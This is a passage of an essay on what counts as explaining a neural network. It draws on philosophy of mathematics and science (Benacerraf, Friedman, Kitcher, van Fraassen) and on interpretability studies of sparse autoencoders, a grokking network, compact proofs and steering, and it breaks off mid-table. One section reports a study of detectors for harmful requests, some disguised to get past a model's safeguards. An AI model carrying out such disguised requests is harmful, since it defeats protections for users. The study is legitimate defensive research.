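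Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1965 that numbers are not sets. If 3 were a set, it would have to be a particular set, so at most one of these systems could identify it correctly. But nothing about numbers favours either von Neumann's 3 or Zermelo's, because both do everything that arithmetic requires of 3. According to D'Alessandro, most philosophers of mathematics accept this reasoning. The rotated networks are in a similar position, since their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

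### D'Alessandro's argument

While Benacerraf asked what numbers are, D'Alessandro asks what anyone learns by treating them as sets, and answers that they learn nothing of substance. For him, an explanation either answers why something is so or makes something obscure intelligible, and he claims that reducing arithmetic to set theory does neither. He doesn't deny that set theory explains some facts about numbers, such as why the collection of all whole numbers has the smallest infinite size. That explanation treats the collection as a set but doesn't assume that each number is a set.

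He begins with a simpler case, the ordered pair (x, y), in which the order of the items matters. The standard encoding is {{x}, {x, y}}. It works because two such sets are equal only if their first items match and their second items match, which is all that mathematicians require of a pair. Ernst Schröder stated this requirement in 1895, about twenty years before anyone defined pairs as sets, and nobody learned anything new about order from the encoding. D'Alessandro thinks that the encoding of numbers arose in much the same way. Mathematicians already knew which properties they wanted, found several constructions that had them, and chose von Neumann's because it was convenient.

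His other positive evidence is that number theorists borrow freely from algebraic geometry, logic and Fourier analysis when these help with a problem, but make no such use of the idea that numbers are sets. This evidence is indirect, since mathematicians could be neglecting a useful idea. Much of D'Alessandro's case therefore depends on his answers to four philosophers who have given reasons to think that the reduction does explain.

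Eric Steinhart argues that the numbers are von Neumann's sets, in which case the reduction would tell us what numbers are. He says that counting requires each number to have a set of all the smaller numbers, and that these sets are von Neumann's. D'Alessandro replies that Zermelo's sets exist as well and meet the same requirements, so a parallel argument would prove that the numbers are Zermelo's sets.

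Penelope Maddy asked in 1981 why a × b always equals b × a. The usual proof from the axioms of arithmetic shows that it does but, in her view, not why. She thought sets do better because one can match the pairs formed from sets A and B with the pairs formed from B and A, just as a rectangle of dots keeps the same number when turned on its side. D'Alessandro agrees that the rectangle may explain the fact, but someone who has never heard of set theory can use it equally well.

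Philip Kitcher suggested in 1978 that reducing arithmetic to set theory reveals a kinship between arithmetic and abstract algebra. D'Alessandro considers the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way. Algebra helps to explain this theorem by showing that it is one instance of a pattern found in many other systems, but the algebra doesn't depend on treating any number as a set.

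W. V. Quine held that encodings of this kind replace confused ideas with clear ones. D'Alessandro answers that people already understood numbers and pairs well, arguably better than they understand sets. He agrees that an encoding can clarify an idea, but thinks infinitesimals are a better example. Early users of calculus treated these infinitely small quantities as zero in one step of a calculation and as more than zero in another. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson constructed a number system in which infinitesimals behave consistently. His system made the idea intelligible and helped to explain how calculus had succeeded for so long without a sound foundation.

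### What a second complete account adds

The weights of a network are already a complete account of its computation at the lowest level. A dictionary with no reconstruction error would give a second complete account of the activations. By D'Alessandro's standard, the dictionary explains something only if it lets us answer a question that we couldn't answer from the weights, or makes something obscure intelligible.

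Dictionaries have a better chance of explaining activations than von Neumann's sets had of explaining numbers, because numbers were already clear before anyone encoded them and activations are not. A good dictionary might clarify activations as Robinson clarified infinitesimals, but accuracy alone would not be enough, as the rotations show.

D'Alessandro also suggests why reductions in the natural sciences nearly always explain, while some in mathematics don't. Mathematicians can adopt an encoding because it is neat and convenient, but scientists usually want independent evidence that the things a theory describes exist. This is why many physicists remain unconvinced that particles are tiny strings. Such evidence also shows how the two levels are connected, and facts about that connection tend to be explanatory. A researcher who accepts a dictionary because it reconstructs activations well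 with few active entries is choosing it the way a mathematician can choose an encoding. Evidence that the network computes with the dictionary's features would make the dictionary more like a scientific reduction, such as the kinetic theory of gases.

### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, investigated how much one can learn from complete data about a machine that engineers already understand. They used a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire in the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They recorded the simulated chip while it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

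They knew that a successful analysis should find that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and passes numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. It should also find that this unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording borrowed one method from the study of brain damage. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all the games from doing so, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call one of the 186 a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need during start-up and the others did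 not.

The method closest to a sparse dictionary was non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activity of all the transistors as a weighted sum of a few patterns, with no negative numbers. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, a number chosen by hand to give the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals of known purpose. Two patterns closely tracked the clock signals that synchronise the chip, and another tracked the signal that switches it between reading from memory and writing to it. Someone could correctly label these patterns "clock" and "read or write" and still know very little about how the chip processes information.

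This is limited evidence about modern dictionaries, because six patterns are a very coarse description of 3,510 transistors, while a sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the activation has entries. Jonas and Kording also point out that their method could find only linear relationships, that it ignored the chip's hierarchy, and that starting up a game uses only some of what the chip can do. The result does count against the common assumption that complete data and correct labels will lead to an understanding of the machine.

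### Explaining the training instead

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Kording find networks that learn to recognise objects far easier to understand through the code that defines them than through their weights or the responses of individual units. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define such a network, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code specifies the architecture (how the layers connect), the objective (the error that training is meant to reduce) and the learning rule (how each error changes the weights). Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains too may be easier to understand through their rules of learning and development.

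This explains how a network can come to recognise objects at all, but it explains much less about what a particular network does. The same code, run once on photographs of birds and once on X-rays, produces two networks with different abilities, and nothing in the code accounts for the difference. The code, the training data and the random starting weights would together determine every final weight, but they would be yet another complete account, and someone who had them would still have to train the network and study it to find out what it had learned. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) makes the similar point that researchers can know an artificial network's connections, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and every training example, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

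Weights are also more useful for explanation than the proposal suggests. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. To do this, the network must match points in the two images that show the same point on an object. By tracing the strength and sign of its weights, they found that it relied mainly on negative weights to suppress wrong matches, rather than on positive weights to find right ones. The explanation came from a general pattern in the weights, which they could state in a sentence.

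### The charge of reductionism

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott believe the whole field of mechanistic interpretability is mistaken about reduction. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary for the online magazine AI Frontiers, they compare large AI models with the weather, living things and minds. They argue that the useful patterns in such complex systems appear at higher levels. Meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

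They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to take in probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably have been much smaller. A summary that leaves out the rare and awkward cases would be shorter, but those are often the cases in which a model is dangerous. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks has helped to develop.

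In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Iwan Williams and colleagues reject the charge that looking for mechanisms commits researchers to starting from the smallest parts. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, often nested inside one another, and no level is more mechanistic than the others. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple step in one mechanism, and is itself produced by a smaller mechanism of ion channels that open and close.

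Williams and colleagues seem to be right on this point. Meteorologists explain rain by describing how warm, moist air rises and cools, a mechanism they can describe without mentioning individual molecules. Dictionary features are also patterns across many neurons, much like the patterns Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study, so the two sides differ more in their hopes than in the level they study.

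The argument about length is harder to answer. It gives strong reason to doubt that a whole model can be summed up in a paragraph, but weaker reason to doubt that a single ability can be, as the short description of InceptionV1's curve detectors illustrates. Even then, a description of the usual cases may not help readers anticipate the unusual ones.

### Where the comparison with arithmetic fails

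The comparison between dictionaries and sets fails in at least two ways. First, von Neumann's and Zermelo's systems preserve every truth of arithmetic, while actual dictionaries lose part of every activation, so the comparison makes dictionaries seem more accurate than they are.

The other difference favours dictionaries. Researchers can change a network's activations and see what happens, but they can't do this with numbers. Nobody can remove a member from von Neumann's 3 and check whether 3 + 4 is still 7, so there is no experimental evidence for preferring his system to Zermelo's.

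Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b, and two later units use them. One computes a + b and affects the language of the model's reply, and the other computes a − b and affects its tone. When a = 3 and b = 4, the units output 7 and −1. One could re-encode the layer as s = a + b and d = a − b, from which a and b are easy to recover, so both descriptions are complete. But setting a to 0 makes the outputs 4 and −4, which changes both language and tone, while setting s to 0 and keeping d at −1 makes them 0 and −1, which changes only the language.

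The experiment shows that s and d correspond to separate effects in the network, and that a and b don't. Someone using the first description could produce the same change by setting a to −0.5 and b to 0.5, so neither description gives a false prediction. The second lets us say briefly what each part does, and it can do so because of how the later units work.

Such experiments are only as informative as the behaviour measured. Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor, but the results still suggested that some parts were devoted to *Donkey Kong*. They think the experiment would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one sum, while they disabled its parts.

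## The view that explaining means covering many cases with few principles

Unificationists think that deriving the gas law from the laws that govern molecules explains it because those laws account for far more than the pressure of a gas. On this view, an account of a neural network should be judged by how many separate facts people must still accept without explanation once they have it. A re-encoding with a separate entry for every input does not reduce that number, however accurate it is.

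### Friedman's count of brute facts

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) thinks the kinetic theory would add nothing to understanding if physicists could derive only the gas law from it, because it would replace one brute fact about gases with another about molecules. But the laws of mechanics that yield the gas law also yield Graham's law, which describes how fast different gases spread, and the amounts of heat needed to warm them. They yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies too. Physicists once had to accept all these facts separately and now have to accept only mechanics. For Friedman, science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must take as given.

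For Friedman, the facts left unexplained can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics. He rejects the idea that explaining means relating the unfamiliar to the familiar, because most people are familiar with refrigerators but don't understand them. An account of a neural network could therefore use unfamiliar concepts and still explain it, provided it left fewer facts unexplained.

Someone could cheat when counting facts by joining Kepler's laws, Galileo's law and the gas law with "and" and calling the result one law. To prevent this, Friedman counts a statement as several if it divides into parts that people could accept on separate evidence. Astronomers had good evidence for Kepler's laws without knowing anything about gases, so the combined law still counts as several. Friedman admits that he can say little about what makes evidence separate, and Philip Kitcher later found technical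 faults in his way of counting. Friedman's basic idea still helps with re-encodings. A lookup table of activations is a long list joined by "and", so it counts as many facts even if all its rows are in one file.

### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) proposed counting patterns of argument instead of laws. One of his examples starts from the sentence "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" (homozygous organisms have two copies of the same gene variant). Replacing the specific terms with letters gives "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". An argument pattern consists of a series of such sentences, instructions for filling in the letters, and a statement of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. The instructions for this example might require A to be a gene variant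 and P to be a bodily trait.

On Kitcher's account, a derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies what scientists believe. A set unifies better the more conclusions it yields and the fewer patterns it uses. Kitcher also bans using a pattern selectively, so someone who explains the path of Mars with a pattern can't refuse to explain the path of Venus with it when the premises hold there too.

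These rules would be worthless if any pattern were allowed. The single pattern "F, therefore F" yields every accepted statement as a conclusion if F can stand for any of them. Kitcher therefore adds that patterns must be stringent, meaning that they substantially restrict which arguments fit them. But a pattern so strict that only one argument fits it unifies nothing.

Re-encodings can fall at either extreme. "The activation is what you get by rotating these numbers back" fits every possible activation of every network, so it is as empty as "F, therefore F". In a lookup table, each row is a separate pattern that fits one case. A sparse dictionary lies between these extremes because it fits well only activations close to a sum of a few of its directions. Kitcher leaves open how to weigh stringency against the number of patterns and conclusions, so his theory does not determine exactly where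 between the extremes the best dictionary lies.

### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network did the clock arithmetic mentioned earlier. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113). It soon answered those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

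One could describe the trained network with a table of 12,769 sums. The table would predict the network's answers almost perfectly, but each row would be a separate fact. The row giving 37 as the answer to 100 + 50 would not rule out any answer to 100 + 51.

Nanda and colleagues' account replaces the rows with rotations. Take a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. Place each number n on a circle at the angle wn. Since 113w is a whole number of turns, 150 and 37 fall on the same point, which takes care of the wrap-around. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle for each input, and its middle layers combine them:

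cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Its output layer then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, the frequency k = 14 gives the wrong answer, 45, a score of 0.998, almost as high as the score for the correct answer, 37. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would total 5 and 45 would total about 1.4, because 45 has negative scores at two of the other frequencies.

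This account shows why the network gets unseen sums right. The network has to place 113 numbers at suitable angles and combine the angles in the same way every time. Each number appears in 225 of the 12,769 pairs, so on average about 68 training pairs help fix its position. Once the network has placed 100 and 50 correctly, it can add them whether or not that pair was in the training data. In Kitcher's terms, one argument pattern yields all 12,769 conclusions. The pattern is also stringent, since a network that had merely memorised the sums would not be expected to contain these angles.

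Nanda and colleagues supported the account with the kind of evidence mechanists ask for. The network gives 113 scores for each pair, or about 1.44 million scores. Five cosine waves, each with one fitted coefficient, explain 95% of the variance in these scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the simplified version does the task slightly better than the actual network. The account is therefore an idealisation, and it fits some parts of the network less well than others. For 79 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, a single frequency explained less than 85% of the variance.

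The same account also covers the sudden improvement in training. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training pairs without them. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built up the rotation method until about pass 9,400. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, while a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A table of the finished network's sums would not have revealed any of these stages.

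It is less clear how far the pattern extends. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other prime numbers and different numbers of layers. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts later findings that networks learn different circuits for this task under different training settings. Researchers have also published conflicting accounts of networks trained on related operations.

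### Short accounts that fail to explain

Unification has trouble accounting for the direction of explanation. Given the sun's position, one can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow. But the height explains the shadow, not the reverse. Kitcher hopes to account for this difference through unification itself. He thinks that people's beliefs about what causes what derive from the patterns of argument that best organise their knowledge. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that his theory cannot account for the difference.

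The adding network shows the difficulty. The trigonometry that gets the answer 37 from the inputs 100 and 50 can also get 50 from 37 and 100. This backward pattern has as many conclusions as the forward one and looks just as stringent. Yet the answer did not cause anyone to enter 50. Researchers can rule out the backward pattern because they know the order of the network's calculations, but then they are relying on causes as well as unification.

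Brevity alone is also a poor guide. The shortest account of the network's answers is that it outputs a + b modulo 113. This rule covers every pair, including those left out of training, and needs no cosine waves, but it only restates the task that Nanda and colleagues set. The longer account is better only if the facts to be explained include what happens inside the network as well as its answers. Unificationists therefore have to specify what is to be explained before they count cases or principles.

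In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, connects brevity with understanding. He holds that people understand something better when they can generate more useful information from a short, accurate representation of it. For example, someone who knows the rotation method can write it on an index card and use it to work out what would happen if the network lost one of its frequencies.

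The zip file that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention raises an obvious objection to this view. A zip program replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. It would greatly shrink the table of sums, because each row is the row above shifted by one place. The compressed file would regenerate every sum, but people who studied its bytes would probably learn nothing about addition, let alone about the network. Wilkenfeld can reply that nobody can use the file in that form to answer questions. That seems right, but it makes understanding depend on what a particular person can do with a representation, which a count of bits cannot measure.

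### Counting the bits in a sparse code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who must be able to rebuild them to within a fixed error. The sender could transmit every entry of every activation, or transmit the SAE's dictionary once and then, for each activation, only which features are active and how strongly. Among SAEs that meet the error limit, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the one with the smallest description length, which is the total number of bits sent.

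An idealised case shows how much a dictionary could save. An activation with 768 entries at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits. Suppose that a dictionary of 24,576 features can rebuild it from just 32 of them:

- Identifying the 32 active features takes log₂ C(24,576, 32) ≈ 349 bits, where C(24,576, 32) is the number of ways to choose 32 items from 24,576.
- Giving their strengths at 8 bits each takes 32 × 8 = 256 bits.

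The total is about 605 bits, a tenth of the original. The dictionary has 24,576 × 768 entries, which take up about 151 million bits at 8 bits each. The sender saves 6,144 − 605 = 5,539 bits per activation, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after roughly 27,000 activations. Since researchers train SAEs on millions or billions of activations, the dictionary's size soon hardly matters.

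Ayonrinde and colleagues made a similar estimate for an actual SAE trained on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They used a simpler formula, L(B + log₂ D), where L is the number of active features, B the bits for each strength and D the size of the dictionary. It slightly overestimates the number of bits needed because it also encodes the order of the features, which is unnecessary. With 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits each, it gives 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the raw activation. They report 13,993 bits for a lookup table with an entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, but their formula gives about 2,006. The formula adds the 7 bits for strength to the 1,999 needed to pick an entry, whereas multiplying them gives 13,993. The table still needs more bits than the SAE, even before counting those needed to describe its enormous dictionary.

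The paper acknowledges that the comparison with raw activations is slightly unfair, because the SAE explained only 93% of the variance, but the effect is larger than that suggests. Suppose that the dictionary in the idealised case also left 7% unexplained, spread evenly over the entries. The errors would be about a quarter as large as the original values, so transmitting them at the original precision would take about 6 bits per entry instead of 8. That adds roughly 4,700 bits, for a total of nearly 5,300. The saving falls from 90% to about 14%, so most of it came from omitting the unexplained variance.

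Description length improves on sparsity as a way to choose between dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, holding the reconstruction error fixed. Small dictionaries with many active features learned fragments that could belong to almost any digit, while large dictionaries with few active features learned shapes close to whole digits from the data set. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. This resembles the compromise Kitcher wanted between patterns that fit anything and patterns that fit one case. The experiment was small, though, and the evidence that strokes are the right parts is that they look right to people.

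The two criteria also differ over feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently. A dictionary could have one feature for each property or separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The split version has fewer active features on average, 0.19 instead of 0.20, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But recording which features are active takes about 0.95 bits per input with the split and 0.94 without it, so description length favours the two simple features. If A and B nearly always occurred together, in 9% of inputs, the split would need only 0.60 bits. The combined feature would then reflect a real regularity in the data.

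Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity as well as brevity: people must be able to understand each active feature separately and combine those understandings to understand the whole. A zip file fails this requirement because what a pointer stands for depends on other parts of the file. They concede that, strictly speaking, someone must still interpret the features to get an explanation in words.

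### Whether the network is the shorter description

Interpretability researchers have argued in an online forum about whether SAEs provide shorter descriptions than the network itself. Both sides accepted that an SAE takes more bits than the neurons do to describe the network alone. The defender of SAEs replied that researchers want to describe the network together with the data it processes. A new input may only combine circuits they have already described, so the description need not grow in proportion to the data.

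His critic doubted that anyone had defined the terms well enough to test this. It was unclear what counts as a part, when a part is active, and which ways of compressing the list are allowed. If any computer program is allowed, an SAE is unlikely to be the shortest description.

The idealised case supports the critic on this last point. Anyone who has the network's weights can regenerate its activations from the input text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token takes about 16 bits, compared with 605 for the sparse code. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, or 4 billion bits at 32 bits each. After about 6.5 million tokens, sending the weights and the text takes fewer bits than sending the dictionary and the sparse codes. The friend also gets the activations of every layer without error. So the best description by length alone is an unaltered copy of the network.

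Description length can therefore compare dictionaries, but it can't show that a dictionary explains anything. The defender of SAEs came to a similar view during the exchange and replaced the word "explanation" with "description", because an explanation must also cover what the parts mean. Another participant proposed treating a formal proof about the network's behaviour as the explanation and measuring the proof's length instead.

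### Proofs that a network is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They aimed to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

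One can always prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on every input, but this proof is extremely long and requires no understanding of the model. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. The interesting proofs are short but guarantee a high accuracy, and Gross and colleagues expected that finding them would require knowing how the model works.

Each model has a single attention head, a component that sets how much each input number influences the output. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore assume the least favourable order each time, instead of checking every order separately, and lose little accuracy. They also showed that a model must be right on an input if it is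 right on certain simpler inputs containing at most three different numbers, which greatly reduces the number of cases to check.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ (1.07 billion) |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ (16,384) |
| Also group together numbers well below the maximum | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,192) |

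The last column counts the values still needed to determine a model's behaviour if the assumptions about its structure are correct. A proof that runs the model on every input uses no such assumptions, so it leaves all 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs unexplained, or 1.07 billion values. This measure is close to what Friedman wanted to count, the facts that people must accept without explanation. Across the 102 methods that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained.

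A mistaken interpretation can't lead to a false guarantee, because the proof assumes that whatever the interpretation leaves out does as much harm as possible. A poor interpretation gives a true but weak result, such as a guarantee of at least 5% accuracy for a model that is almost always right. A better one should allow a higher guarantee for a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this in proofs that treat the attention head as responding only to the size of a number. The guarantee was higher for models in which this simplification was closer to the truth, although in the clearest case that closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models.

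Requiring a proof also rules out accounts that are short but don't explain the model. "The model outputs the largest number" is shorter than any account of the attention head, but it is the claim to be proved, so it can't serve as the proof. A zip file of the model's answers can't either, because the proof has to start from the weights. A short proof therefore has to use some regularity in the weights.

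A weak guarantee doesn't always mean that the account is bad. In one case, Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, and the combined error was small too. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst way, which made its limit on the total error larger by orders of magnitude and left the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, researchers could understand a large network's mechanism well and still have no compact proof that it works. As one remedy, they suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving a limit for the worst case.

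The researchers also tested the compact-proof method on 604 models that pick the maximum of a different number of inputs, but these were still attention-only transformers doing the same toy task. They left larger models, and the kind of layer that did the trigonometry in the adding network, to later work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which also gives a formula for unification, presents compact proofs as a way to assess any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The original experiments support the narrower claim that understanding a very small network can cut the work of proving its accuracy by a factor of millions, though the shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy.

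## The view that feature dictionaries are tools for inquiry

Gross and colleagues judged an account of a network partly by whether it let them prove a guarantee with less work. Many interpretability researchers now judge feature dictionaries similarly, by what people can do with them. On this view, a dictionary is a tool for finding and testing explanations and doesn't have to be an explanation itself.

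### The Fourier transform

Engineers already rely on a re-encoding of this kind. The Fourier transform rewrites a series of readings as a sum of waves. It turns four readings, x₀ to x₃, into four new numbers, one for each whole number k from 0 to 3:

Xₖ = x₀ + x₁ cos(πk/2) + x₂ cos(πk) + x₃ cos(3πk/2)

The wave for k completes k cycles over the four readings, and Xₖ measures how strongly the readings follow that wave. The full formula also has sine terms, but they are zero for the two signals below.

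For the signal (1, 0, −1, 0) and k = 1, the cosines are also 1, 0, −1 and 0, so X₁ = 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. For k = 0 the cosines are all 1, so X₀ = 1 − 1 = 0. The complete result is (0, 2, 0, 2). At these four moments a cosine wave with three cycles has the same values as one with a single cycle, so the two 2s describe one oscillation. The signal (1, 0, 0, 0), a click followed by silence, becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). It contains every wave equally, so the transformed version is no simpler than the original.

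Anyone can recover the oscillation and the click exactly from their transforms. Apart from a constant factor, the transform also preserves lengths and angles, as rotations of a network's activations do. It is equally accurate for both signals, so its accuracy can't explain its usefulness, which depends on the signal and the question. Someone who wants to know when the click happened would do better to look at the original readings.

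Suppose a mechanic records the vibration of a machine and finds a strong wave at 25 cycles per second. The main shaft turns 1,500 times a minute, which is also 25 times a second, so she suspects the shaft is unbalanced. If she is right, running the machine faster should raise the frequency by the same proportion. The unbalanced shaft explains the vibration. The transform helped her think of this explanation and test it, but she could not have learned what was wrong with the machine from a list of frequencies alone.

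A sparse autoencoder could help a researcher in the same way, by drawing attention to a feature that is active whenever a model makes some mistake. But it is less dependable than the Fourier transform, which loses no information and simplifies known kinds of signals. Because the autoencoder's dictionary is learned from a sample of activations and loses part of each one, researchers have to find out by experiment where it helps.

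### Questions and the people who ask them

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives this view some philosophical support. Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that context determines what the question is. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, one can ask why it answered "Paris" rather than "Lyon", or why it gave one word rather than a full sentence. The features that represent France might help answer the first question, and those that track the style of the conversation might help answer the second. The list of active features is the same in both cases, so the list alone is not enough to answer either question.

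Van Fraassen thinks context can even reverse the direction of an explanation. In his story of the tower and its shadow, a man chooses the tower's height so that the shadow will reach a certain terrace at sunset, and the shadow therefore helps explain the height.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this allows too much. If context alone decides which facts are relevant, then the positions of the planets explain a person's death whenever the people asking believe in astrology. The objection seems right, since context can determine which question someone is asking but not whether the answer is correct. It also applies to feature labels, because a label can match what a researcher hoped to find and still have nothing to do with the model's behaviour.

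In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. This depends on their skills as well as on the theory. An experienced engineer, unlike a beginner, can tell from a spectrum how a filter will change the sound. By the same test, a dictionary is intelligible to a researcher who can predict from the active features roughly what the model will do if one is removed. De Regt also requires explanations to fit the evidence, so skill with a dictionary would not be enough for understanding.

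Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several overlapping models for different purposes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* they doubt that a network has a "One True Decomposition", and suggest that different decompositions may suit people who want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their pluralism still requires an account to get the causes right, so it is more demanding than the idea that a dictionary is good if people find it handy.

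### Detecting harmful requests

If a dictionary is a tool, researchers should compare it with other tools. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for detectors of harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful requests were disguised to get past the model's safeguards. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different disguises.

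The simplest detector was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with weights learned from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected a detector based on a few dictionary features to do better on the new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in the training data. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The probe scored over 0.999 on the new prompts. A detector using a single feature couldn't separate even the training prompts well. One using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

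They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on the new ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost some information about harm, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed it.

It is less clear whether the result shows that the dictionary describes the model incorrectly. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe could be combining many concepts that the dictionary correctly separates. Alternatively, the SAE might have failed to learn a concept that the model does have. They ended up unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten the probe.

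Smith and colleagues found the dictionary useful for checking their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They investigated and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. They suspect they might never have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

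Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results without SAEs when looking for accidental patterns and poor-quality data. One can, for instance, read the texts that a linear probe scores most highly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about this line of research, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about, so more accurate re-encodings may not be more useful.

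### Steering a model towards a topic

Researchers can also use a dictionary to steer a model, which means changing its activations so that its replies include some concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with other methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0. A separate test measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

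| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Train a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Learn one direction for both detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
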